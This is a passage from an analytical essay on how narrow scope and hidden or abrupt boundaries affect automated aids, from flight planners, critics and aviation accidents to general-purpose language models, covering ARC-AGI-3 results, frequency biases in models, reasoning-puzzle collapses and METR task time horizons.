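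We can use these numbers to estimate roughly when automatic suggestions are worth having. Compared with sketching, they saved four pilots in ten from the slow route in Case 2 and led three more in ten onto the poor route in Case 3. If accepting one plan like the one in Case 3 is as bad as 100 eight-minute detours, automatic suggestions do more good than harm only when situations like Case 2 are at least 75 times as common as situations like Case 3. The counts are too small to rely on the figure of 75, but the calculation shows that the choice depends on how bad each outcome is and how often each situation occurs in real flying. The experiment could not measure how often they occur.

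Planning the route themselves did not reliably keep pilots from the poor plan either. One sketching pilot drew the eastern route in Case 3 with no suggestion from the computer. He chose each leg by which nearby point was further from the storms, and never compared the whole eastern and western routes. Other pilots planned the first part of their flight from the forecast map when they should have used the current weather map, apparently without realising which was on the screen. Layton and colleagues concluded that "avoid excessive automation" is too simple a rule.

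They preferred a planner that would show the best route on each side of a storm and leave the comparison to the pilot. They also proposed that it warn pilots when a suggested route came too close to a developing problem, or not show the route. None of these changes would widen the planner's scope, because it still wouldn't reason about forecast errors. They expected some difficulty even with several suggestions on the screen, since pilots might fixate on those and miss a better route the computer had not found. They did not test any of these designs.

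Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, added 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who share responsibility for planning a flight. They report that a computer's suggestion can strongly influence a decision when it arrives early in a person's assessment of the problem, because it affects both how the person reads the situation and which alternatives seem attractive. Including a second profession makes it less likely that the effect was peculiar to pilots, although both groups used the same tool.

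Their paper also lists four causes of brittleness in tools like this one. Designers may be unable to foresee every situation, or may knowingly choose an oversimplified model to save time or money or because the technology allows nothing better. They may also wrongly predict how their system will behave, or make mistakes in building it. The flight planner's designers knew that the technology limited how it treated forecasts. Their surprise in Case 1 is closer to wrongly predicting how the system would behave, and more weather data would not have prevented it.

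### A program that criticises

If an early suggestion distorts a person's judgment, the person can work first and the computer can comment afterwards. Programs that do this are called critics. A 2003 introduction from DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, describes critics as software that takes in a problem and the user's partial or finished solution and returns a critique. DRDC recommends them for open-ended work, where nobody can put complete knowledge into the program, partly because a critic can work with limited knowledge.

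A critic can therefore be useful despite narrow scope. An automatic assistant that covers only half of a subject will give bad answers, or none, in the other half. A critic with the same coverage can catch errors in its half and make no comment on the rest, leaving users no worse off there than without it. But it may flag a correct answer outside its competence as wrong and lead the user to change it.

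A critic is safer than an automatic assistant only for users who are prepared to disagree with it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a technician working alone gets 85 out of 100 unusual cases right, and an automatic assistant gets five right. If the technician accepts the assistant's answer 40% of the time, as the pilots did in Case 3, and otherwise uses his own, he will get about 53 right. Suppose he instead has a critic that wrongly objects to half of his correct answers and catches none of his mistakes. If he gives way to one objection in five, he will get 76.5 right. If he always gives way, he will get only 42.5 right, which is worse than with the assistant.

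Researchers tested a critic on a real professional task from blood banks. Some patients carry antibodies that attack particular types of donated red cells, and medical technologists have to identify these antibodies before a transfusion. They mix the patient's serum with sample cells of known types and use the pattern of reactions to rule antibodies in or out, and they can easily rule one out too early.

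In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave one group of technologists a computer critic and another group no computer support. Over four test cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). This is far stronger statistical evidence than the pilots' choices in Case 3.

However, the two studies answer different questions, because the pilots' experiment compared several ways of presenting a computer's help and the blood-bank experiment compared a critic with no help. The AIDA result shows that a critic can make skilled people more accurate, but a good automatic assistant might have done so too. A total over four cases is also weak evidence about the boundary, because most of a critic's advantage could come from cases its knowledge covers well. To show that critics make narrow scope less dangerous, researchers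 would need to compare a critic with an automatic assistant that has the same knowledge, on cases outside that knowledge.

The critic responds after users have formed their own answer, which reduces the harm from a hidden boundary. The program has no more knowledge than before, and users may be no better at telling when it is wrong, but they can compare its objection with their own answer. Several of the pilots in Case 3 had no answer of their own when the eastern route appeared on their screens.

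### Flight 4184

In the accident on 31 October 1994, the crew of American Eagle flight 4184 had almost no time to look for problems, unlike the pilots in the flight-planning experiment. According to *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1996), the aircraft, a twin-propeller ATR 72 flying from Indianapolis to Chicago, circled in freezing drizzle at 10,000 feet for about half an hour with the autopilot on while it waited for permission to approach.

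An ATR 72 has rubber strips along the front edge of its wings that inflate to crack off ice. Large drops of freezing drizzle can run back along the wing before they freeze. On this flight, they formed a ridge of ice behind the strips and ahead of the ailerons, the hinged panels near the wingtips that roll the aircraft left or right. The ridge disturbed the air flowing over the ailerons, but the aircraft remained controllable as long as the wing met the air at a shallow angle.

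As the aircraft descended, the crew retracted the flaps, which increased that angle. The air separated from the wing behind the ice, and the force on the ailerons reversed, so the airflow pulled them out of position. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled sharply right to 77 degrees. The pilots briefly reduced the roll, but the aircraft rolled again and crashed into a field near Roselawn, Indiana, less than half a minute after the autopilot disconnected. All 68 people on board died.

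This boundary was abrupt because the wing could carry the ice ridge safely at one angle, but a few degrees more were enough to overturn the aircraft. When the autopilot disconnected, the two pilots had to take over just as the aircraft was hardest to control, so they were not an effective fallback.

The boundary was also hidden. The crew had talked about ice during the wait, so they knew it was there, but they did not know that the wing's protection could not handle that kind of ice. The safety board put much of the blame on ATR, finding that it had not fully told airlines what it already knew about the effects of freezing rain and drizzle. French investigators disputed this and gave more weight to the crew's actions.

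The autopilot may have hidden the boundary further. A pilot whose hands are off the controls doesn't feel the small corrections the autopilot makes, and so can miss a change in how the aircraft handles. The Federal Aviation Administration gave this reason in 1996 when it prohibited autopilot use on aircraft of this type in severe icing. How much difference the autopilot made to flight 4184 is uncertain, because the ailerons moved so suddenly that a pilot flying by hand might have felt little beforehand.

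After the accident, larger rubber strips protected more of each wing, which widened the aircraft's scope to include more kinds of ice. The ban on autopilots, along with descriptions of what severe icing looks like from the cockpit, made the boundary easier to notice. Neither measure made the loss of control more gradual once enough ice had collected behind the new strips. When a boundary is this abrupt, safety depends mostly on warnings and margins, because there is so little time to act after crossing it.

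### Knowing about a fault without knowing the boundary

A crew can know that a part has failed without recognising all the effects of the failure. In February 2009 a Boeing 737 approached Amsterdam with a broken radar altimeter on the captain's side, an instrument that measures height above the ground. According to Feary and Roth, the crew knew about the failure and knew that it did not affect flying by hand, but did not recognise that the faulty readings also went to the autothrottle, which sets engine power. The engines gave less thrust than the approach needed, the aircraft stalled, and the crew could not recover.

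The cockpit display used the same label for two autothrottle behaviours, the one the crew would have expected at that point in the landing and the one actually under way. This is a very clear example of a hidden boundary. Boeing's written procedures already recommended against using the autothrottle connected to a failed altimeter during an approach, but the company had judged that the fault was not a safety hazard and did not address it through training or stronger alerts. A separate label for each behaviour would have made the boundary visible without any change to the altimeter or the autothrottle.

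People can also misjudge automation by relying on it too little. In 2002 two airliners collided near Lake Constance after a crew received conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller and the on-board collision warning system, and followed the controller, who was wrong. According to Feary and Roth, studies ten years later found that crews may still put a controller's instruction before the system's. They add that this is sometimes the right decision, but nobody knows how often. Crews have only seconds to choose, and a general instruction to trust automation more, or to trust it less, does not help them judge which source is more reliable in the situation at hand.

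### An icing aid that showed its changing confidence

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a remedy for hidden boundaries. Their decision aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and respond to ice in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw the aid's confidence, updated continually during the flight.

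An overall figure is of little help to a pilot deciding whether to follow a particular piece of advice, for the same reason that a constant 70.1% confidence was no help to users of the cliff system.

Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better than the other group. The display helped by making the boundary less hidden. The improvement cannot have come from wider scope, because the aid was equally capable in both groups, and the display did not change how suddenly an iced wing stalls.

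This simulator study is the best evidence among these cases that making a boundary visible can prevent harm on its own, but it tested only one aid in one task. With 15 pilots in each group, it is stronger evidence that the confidence display helped than of how much it helped. The pilots were instructors, who may be better than most at doubting a machine. They also met ice far more often than pilots do on ordinary flights, where there are fewer chances to learn what the display means.

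The remedy also depends on the quality of the confidence signal. An icing aid can lower its stated confidence only when something in its data separates the cases it handles well from those it doesn't. The flight planner in Case 3 had no basis for reporting low confidence, because it treated the forecast as certain. Its designers would have had to extend its weather model to account for forecast error before it could warn anyone about the gap between the storms.

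## Has broad pretraining removed narrow scope?

The flight planner and the icing aid could each do only the job it was designed for, so neither could do the other's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch page for two models released in November 2026, lists professional documents, web design, coding, computer use and cybersecurity as uses for both. But this list doesn't show that the models have broad scope, because a model may attempt a job and fail too often.

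### How one model came to do many jobs

*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains why training a model mainly to predict the next word produces broad ability. Internet text contains examples of many tasks. A model has to condense the preceding passage to predict well what follows "In summary", and it has to add to predict what follows "17 + 34 =". A single model can therefore learn tasks that used to require several specialised systems.

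The results on professional work are now good, though most of the published figures come from the developers. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports gains for Astra, the stronger of the two models, on long assignments in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI also says Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of legal assignments where one invented citation reduces the score to zero. That is impressive, but Astra could still have failed most of the legal assignments.

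One of OpenAI's figures is more useful for judging scope. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test that requires the model to pick the right figures out of real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Astra could get this result by having a 91% chance of success on every question, or by always answering 62.5% of the questions correctly and always failing the rest. For a job that requires 80% success, its scope on this test would be 100% in the first case and 62.5% in the second. For a job that requires 95%, its scope would be zero in the first case and still 62.5% in the second.

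### Games without instructions

People have written at length about work like this, so a model may do it well because its training data included many similar cases. To find out how a model handles something new, testers have to invent tasks. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, created ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, and ARC Prize keeps most of the games private so that nobody can memorise them.

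Models improved quickly at these games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models*. By 24 July the record was 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 62.7% under the same kind of test conditions.

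Another figure for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, circulated more widely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with its reasoning setting switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

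The 62.7% is the right figure to compare with the score in March. But the harnesses, as ARC Prize describes them, differ in how much the model can remember, not in the information it gets about the games. A customer who uses a model with its developer's own memory features may therefore get performance closer to the higher score, so scope in practice depends on both the model and the software around it. OpenAI found the same with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official harness. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) implies a starting score nearer 13%, so the two percentages probably come from different sets of games.

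ARC-AGI-3 also rewards solving a game in few moves, so none of these scores is a success rate. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is a demanding comparison, since ARC Prize took the median only from players who finished the level.

By late November the leading models had nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not name the harness, but it puts GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these figures should be compared with the 99.9%, not the 62.7%. It also shows that the ability is spread unevenly among models. The earlier versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ask for the rule behind a puzzle without any exploring.

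| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, updated version | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

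Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are nearly equal on the two older tests and 70 points apart on the newest. A difference in harness could account for part of that gap, but probably not all of it. These are all general-purpose models, so broad pretraining cannot be the whole reason some of them can now play unfamiliar games. The gap also means a good score on one kind of novel task is poor evidence of how a model will do on the next kind.

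### General procedures or more cases covered

Two things could explain the widening scope. A model may have learned general procedures that carry over to cases unlike anything in its training data, or the training data may now cover so many cases that few requests are really new. Either would explain success on ordinary requests, but only general procedures would help with unusual ones.

An image classifier usually loses accuracy when the pictures change in kind, for example from photographs to drawings. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared many classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that accuracy on the changed pictures could mostly be predicted from accuracy on the ordinary ones. They called any accuracy beyond that prediction *effective robustness*. If classifiers that get 76% of photographs right usually get 25% of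 drawings right, for example, then a new classifier that gets 76% of photographs and 60% of drawings right has an effective robustness of 35 percentage points.

Those are roughly the figures for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a standard classifier that was equally accurate on photographs. CLIP looked like strong evidence that broad pretraining teaches something general about what objects look like, whatever the style of the picture.

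In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) then looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. They separately examined the ways CLIP differed from older classifiers: the size of its training set, the variety of its images, its use of text during training and afterwards, and its training objective. Only the variety of the images made much difference. That favours the coverage explanation, since images collected from all over the internet already include plenty of drawings.

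A varied training set may teach a model the general idea, or it may simply contain images like the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and the model still did far better than the older classifiers. But when largely the same group trained models only on photographs, filtering out drawings and other renditions, much of the advantage on drawings disappeared (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025).

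These two results are compatible if the general procedures a model learns work only within limits. A model that has seen some drawings can recognise new ones that look like none of them, while a model that has seen only photographs has trouble with drawings in general. On this view, more data extends a model's scope beyond the cases in the data, but not to kinds of case the data lack. The evidence comes from image models much smaller than the systems of 2026, so it can inform how we think about language models but does not measure their scope.

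### Common answers and rare ones

McCoy and colleagues looked for the same limit in language models. They chose tasks that a simple rule solves completely, so a system that had learned the rule would do equally well on common and rare versions. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, often used online to hide spoilers, is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, but no harder to decode.

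GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for the three most common shifts, which are 1, 3 and 13. For each of the other 22, its accuracy was below 3%. If 50% success is good enough and all 25 shifts are equally likely to come up, GPT-4's scope was 12%. If nearly all the messages came from puzzle forums that use a shift of 13, its scope was close to 100%. This example shows why general-purpose models can seem to have almost unlimited scope. The tasks people often write about are probably mostly the ones they often need done, so training data and demand favour the same cases.

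The other tasks gave similar results. All five models in the study were better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, and better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 applied the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit much more accurately than an equally simple formula with no everyday use.

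The probability of the answer mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden sentence was an ordinary one, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

In a cipher only one answer fits the coded message, so the first term on the right should determine the answer. But a model estimates that term imperfectly and gives wrong answers some probability, so the second term, how common the answer is in general, can make a wrong answer the most probable. GPT-4 once decoded a sentence about names being "chanted for security reasons" as "changed for security reasons". Suppose its estimate of the first term was ten times higher for "chanted", but the sentence with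 "changed" was fifty times more common. The wrong answer would then be five times as probable as the right one.

These results concern models from 2023 and 2024. McCoy and colleagues mostly gave the models a plain request and no help, and they argued only that rare tasks are harder than common ones, not that they are impossible. GPT-4 did better on ciphers when they asked it to reason step by step, but it still favoured common shifts and probable sentences.

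*When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024) repeated the tests on o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. o1 did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks such as the second-letter acronyms. But it was still more accurate on common tasks and probable answers, and it needed less reasoning to get them right. This is good evidence that extra training can shrink the bias, but it only weakly indicates how large the bias is in the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 two years later.

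A model can also get around this by writing code, which replaces a rare task with a common one. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could write and run code. Few texts show how to decode a shift of 12, but a great many show how to write a short program, and the program works for any shift. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run its own code in a separate test. In a maze patrolled by guards, it wrote separate programs to find its way, fight and predict the patrols.

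Coverage of programming can in this way supply a general procedure for many other subjects. It helps most when someone can state the rules of a task exactly and check the result, and much less with writing a letter of condolence.

### What stays outside

Models usually do worse on a task when there is little text about it, and even small differences between tasks can matter. McCoy and colleagues also tested five variants of Pig Latin, a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to its end and adds a syllable. The variants differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel. In a large collection of training text, the four established endings appeared 68, 46, 26 and 8 times, and the fifth, which the researchers made up, never appeared. For four of the five models, accuracy at writing Pig Latin depended significantly on the variant.

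If a single letter in Pig Latin can matter this much, dialects and small languages are at a disadvantage. Most of the world's languages have very little text online, so a model sees fewer examples of each task in them. The Pig Latin result can't show how large the disadvantage is, since a model may carry over much of what it learned in English. Practices that people seldom write down, such as how one hospital ward hands over patients at night or how a farmer judges a particular field, are harder still for a model.

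Some abilities leave few traces in text anywhere. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, use their title for mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Their list consists of:

- metacognition, which means monitoring one's own work and changing course
- cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt quickly when the rules change
- lifelong learning
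- abductive reasoning, or leaping from observations to a new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

Their explanation is another form of the coverage reading. Models are trained on what people wrote, which mostly leaves out the thinking that produced it. An insight happens once, in private, and people deal with one another's feelings mainly in unrecorded conversations.

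Their main example is a request for a web application with three chess positions in which the player can win in one move. They gave it ten times to each of three leading models of late 2025. The models could write the code for a board with draggable pieces, but they usually filled it with invalid positions. One had White to move with Black already in check, which cannot happen in chess. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had a way around the rare task, because it had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. It didn't use the library for this, and it kept to its failing approach after repeated feedback. Mineault and colleagues think newer models may well have fixed this particular fault.

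One of their other examples is already out of date. They cite the ARC-AGI tests as a case where people quickly work out what to do and models struggle, but a month after the August 2026 version of their paper, GPT-6 Astra beat the median person on almost every level of the newest test. Flexibility in playing games is only part of cognitive flexibility, but the result suggests that models may lag only temporarily in the abilities on the paper's list.

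It also partly supports their explanation, because they argue that progress is fastest where there are clear measures of success and plentiful training data. Once ARC-AGI-3 existed, developers had a target and could have built similar games for practice, though whether any did is not public. Mineault and colleagues sorted the 37 tests that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reported for their late-2025 models by the most advanced ability each one demanded. Very few tests demanded the abilities on their list, and the clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and a test of customer service. The researchers had an OpenAI model do the sorting 50 times, which shows that its answers were stable but not that they were right. If they are right, these models could be weak in an ability without scoring lower on any test their developers report.

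They propose supplying what is missing by training models on records of people's spoken thoughts, eye movements and brain activity, starting with about 500 hours of recordings. They present this as something to test, and recent gains on ARC-AGI-3 make it less clear that such data are necessary.

### Does the old objection still hold?

Woods complained about people's faith in the next advance, and that faith persists. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might later date the creation of artificial general intelligence to "about this model". The history of the ARC tests seems to support Woods's complaint. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 but scored less than 8% on its replacement.

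That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC Prize designs each new test around what current models can't do. McCoy and colleagues also picked tasks on which they expected failures. Searching for weaknesses will nearly always find some, but it doesn't show how often users would encounter them. Developers, by contrast, have an incentive to publish results that make their models look good. Measuring scope would require sampling the situations people actually face, and neither kind of test does that.

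Woods's argument that every system has limits holds for general-purpose models. Their pretraining ends on some date, and Mineault and colleagues point out that current models need retraining on massive datasets to absorb new information, although a search tool can bring in recent facts. But the argument would be equally true of a system that handled 5% of situations and one that handled 99%, so it doesn't show whether scope is still narrow. The optimists Woods criticised could be right that each advance lets systems handle more situations, even if they are wrong about sudden collapse.

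Broad pretraining has mostly removed narrow scope. General-purpose models are not confined to one subject as MYCIN was to a few infections, and code and memory tools have since extended them to some tasks that their training data hardly covered. Reading tasks in IBTimes UK's account of GPT-6.2, such as analysing a state's medical spending, would each once have needed a purpose-built program. Scope remains narrow for people whose language, trade or local practice is poorly recorded, and for work that depends on abilities that text captures badly. The number of people and the amount of work affected are unknown but probably shrinking. The same model could answer a question well for a physician on an ordinary ward and badly for a healer who works in a language with a few thousand speakers.

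## Do general-purpose models fail gradually or suddenly?

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected general knowledge to widen the range of tasks a system handles well and to make its performance decline more gradually outside that range. Broad pretraining has mostly widened the range, but studies of the decline seem to contradict each other. Models often go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong within a short stretch as researchers make one kind of puzzle steadily harder. On software tasks of increasing length, however, success declines slowly, and a model that completes half of the five-hour tasks may still fail a fifth of the half-hour ones. Both results are probably sound, and they differ largely because the researchers score answers differently, plot them against different scales and average over different mixtures of tasks.

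### Puzzles with a cliff

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRD, a set of 2,220 generated puzzles. In the graph version, the model reads a list of one-way links between numbered points, such as 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, and has to give a route from one point to another. In the proof version, the links become rules about people with invented properties (anyone who is "imuack" is also "detmi"), and the model only has to give the next step towards a conclusion.

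Rameshkumar and colleagues measure a puzzle's difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of rounds of search, each going one link further, that a solver needs before it knows which first step is right. They use this instead of the length of the route because a long route can be easy. If every point has only one link leading out of it, the right first step is obvious however far away the goal is. They varied lookahead from 2 to 800 and the number of branches at the starting point from 2 to 16, with ten puzzles for each combination.

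The models had looked excellent on an older set of graph problems. On its hard section, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which are reasoning models like o1, gave a correct route 99% and 96% of the time. But the average lookahead in that section is below 2. On DeepRD, every model's accuracy dropped abruptly to zero or close to it. The drop came latest for R1 and o3-mini, at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when there were many branches. It came earlier for GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3, which don't reason at length. The researchers could afford to run the more capable o3 on only a few sizes. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it found 10% of the routes when there were two branches and none when there were more.

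In the proof version, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed even earlier, at lookaheads of around 16 to 32. It then settled near the level of random guessing, about 50% with two branches and 25% with four.

Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning on 20 large puzzles where it had wrongly reported that no route existed. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a necessary link that was in the list, then followed the wrong branch without further error. The models also failed on long routes with no branches, which required no search. When the researchers listed the links of those routes in the right order, every model was nearly perfect. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in repeatedly finding the right entry in a long, jumbled list without making a mistake.

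Most real problems are not complex enough to trigger this sudden failure. In one large graph of encyclopedic facts, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile. Mathematical proofs come closer. In a collection the researchers examined, half have more than 16 lines and a quarter have more than 32. Proof planning collapsed in that range, although lines are only a rough stand-in for lookahead. When the researchers planted small errors in real proofs and asked models to find them, accuracy again dropped sharply on the longer proofs, though the data were noisy. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones probably handle harder problems before failing, so DeepRD is better evidence of how abruptly models fail than of where failure now starts.

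### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, had reported similar collapses a few months earlier on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models often reasoned less on the hardest versions, even though they had plenty of room to reason more. In a published reply, Lawsen objected that some of the puzzles need exponentially more moves as they get harder. A model that has to write out every move can reach its output limit before it reaches the limit of its reasoning.

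The Tower of Hanoi shows how that can happen. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Suppose that writing one move takes ten tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Fourteen disks then need about 164,000 tokens and fifteen need about 328,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can hold 200,000 tokens, so even if it never made a mistake, it could write out the answer for fourteen disks but not for fifteen.

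In DeepRD, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the puzzle. Rameshkumar and colleagues also checked why each response had ended. R1 and o3-mini rarely hit a length limit, and they tended to write less as the lookahead grew. Output limits therefore don't explain the reasoning models' sudden failures in DeepRD, but they may explain some of those in Apple's study. The reduced effort on Apple's hardest puzzles counts somewhat against Lawsen's explanation, although a model might also stop early because it has predicted that the full answer won't fit.

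### Small errors that add up

Even if output limits don't explain the cliff, the model's error rate per step may not change there. A puzzle counts as solved only if every step is right, so small error rates compound, as they did in the earlier example of ten additions. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, from the first to the last, and its errors are independent, it completes 90% of 10-step solutions, 37% of 100-step solutions and 0.7% of 500-step solutions.

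Whether such a decline looks sudden depends on the scale. The table assumes a model that gets 99.9% of its Tower of Hanoi moves right.

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Success falls from 88% to 2% as five disks are added, which looks like an abrupt boundary on a plot against the number of disks. The decline is smooth when plotted against the number of moves, because every extra 100 moves reduces the remaining chance of success by about a tenth.

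R1's mistakes fit this account fairly well. If it overlooked each link with some small probability, its success rate would fall as the number of links to check grew, and would fall sooner with more branches. The account is probably incomplete, because a link is harder to find in a longer list, so each step may also have become less reliable. Rameshkumar and colleagues did not measure the reliability of individual steps at each size.

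Utsho and colleagues gave nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi, to six models, among them GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Programs checked the solutions and accepted only those that were valid throughout. The researchers report that accuracy was high on easy versions, then dropped rapidly, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that differed from puzzle to puzzle. They had argued beforehand that genuine step-by-step reasoning should degrade gradually, and that an abrupt collapse would point to pattern matching.

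Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this test. It raises the success rate per move to the power of the number of moves, as in the table above, so a reasoner who followed the correct procedure but slipped once in a thousand moves would collapse too. They also define the threshold too generously, as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, and every falling curve has such a point. The size of the drops is better evidence of an abrupt boundary than the existence of a threshold.

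*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) found that accuracy fell gradually as phrases became more complex. The researchers described six imaginary people who were one another's friends, enemies, parents and children, and gave five models phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". The models had to name the person in some tests and write the phrase as a formula in others. Average accuracy was 93.0% for phrases with two relations, 88.2% with three, 86.0% with four and 82.4% with five.

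A constant error rate per relation would produce almost the same figures, although they look like graceful degradation. A model that handled each relation correctly 96.2% of the time would score 92.5%, 89.0%, 85.6% and 82.4% at these four levels. It would score 46% with 20 relations and 2% with 100. The gradual decline in this study and the sudden drops in DeepRD could therefore be the top and bottom of the same kind of curve.

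The close match is partly luck, since the averages combine five models and two sorts of question, and the individual models don't follow it. Llama 3.3 lost 20 points in total, 13 of them between complexity 3 and 4. OpenAI's o3-mini slipped only from 94.4% to 93.1% over the first three levels, then fell to 84.4% at the last. With 320 questions per level, chance is unlikely to explain that fall. It could be the start of a sudden failure, but the test had no harder levels.

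### Tasks measured in human time

Most work, unlike puzzles, has no natural count of steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. It pays experienced people to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a smooth curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

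The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, and the agent usually works several times faster than the person. METR also counts only connected work as a single long task, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task, however long they take altogether.

The ratio of a model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon shows how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model went from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing at a single task length, the two horizons would be the same and the ratio would be 1. The more gradual the decline, the smaller the ratio. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. On METR's curve, that means the odds of success fall by about 45% each time a task doubles in length. This is a gradual decline,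 but the pattern may not hold outside the tasks METR chose. METR's study of other fields, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), left out of its main analysis the cases where the time humans need for a task predicted model success too weakly for a horizon to mean much.

### Is failure equally likely at every moment?

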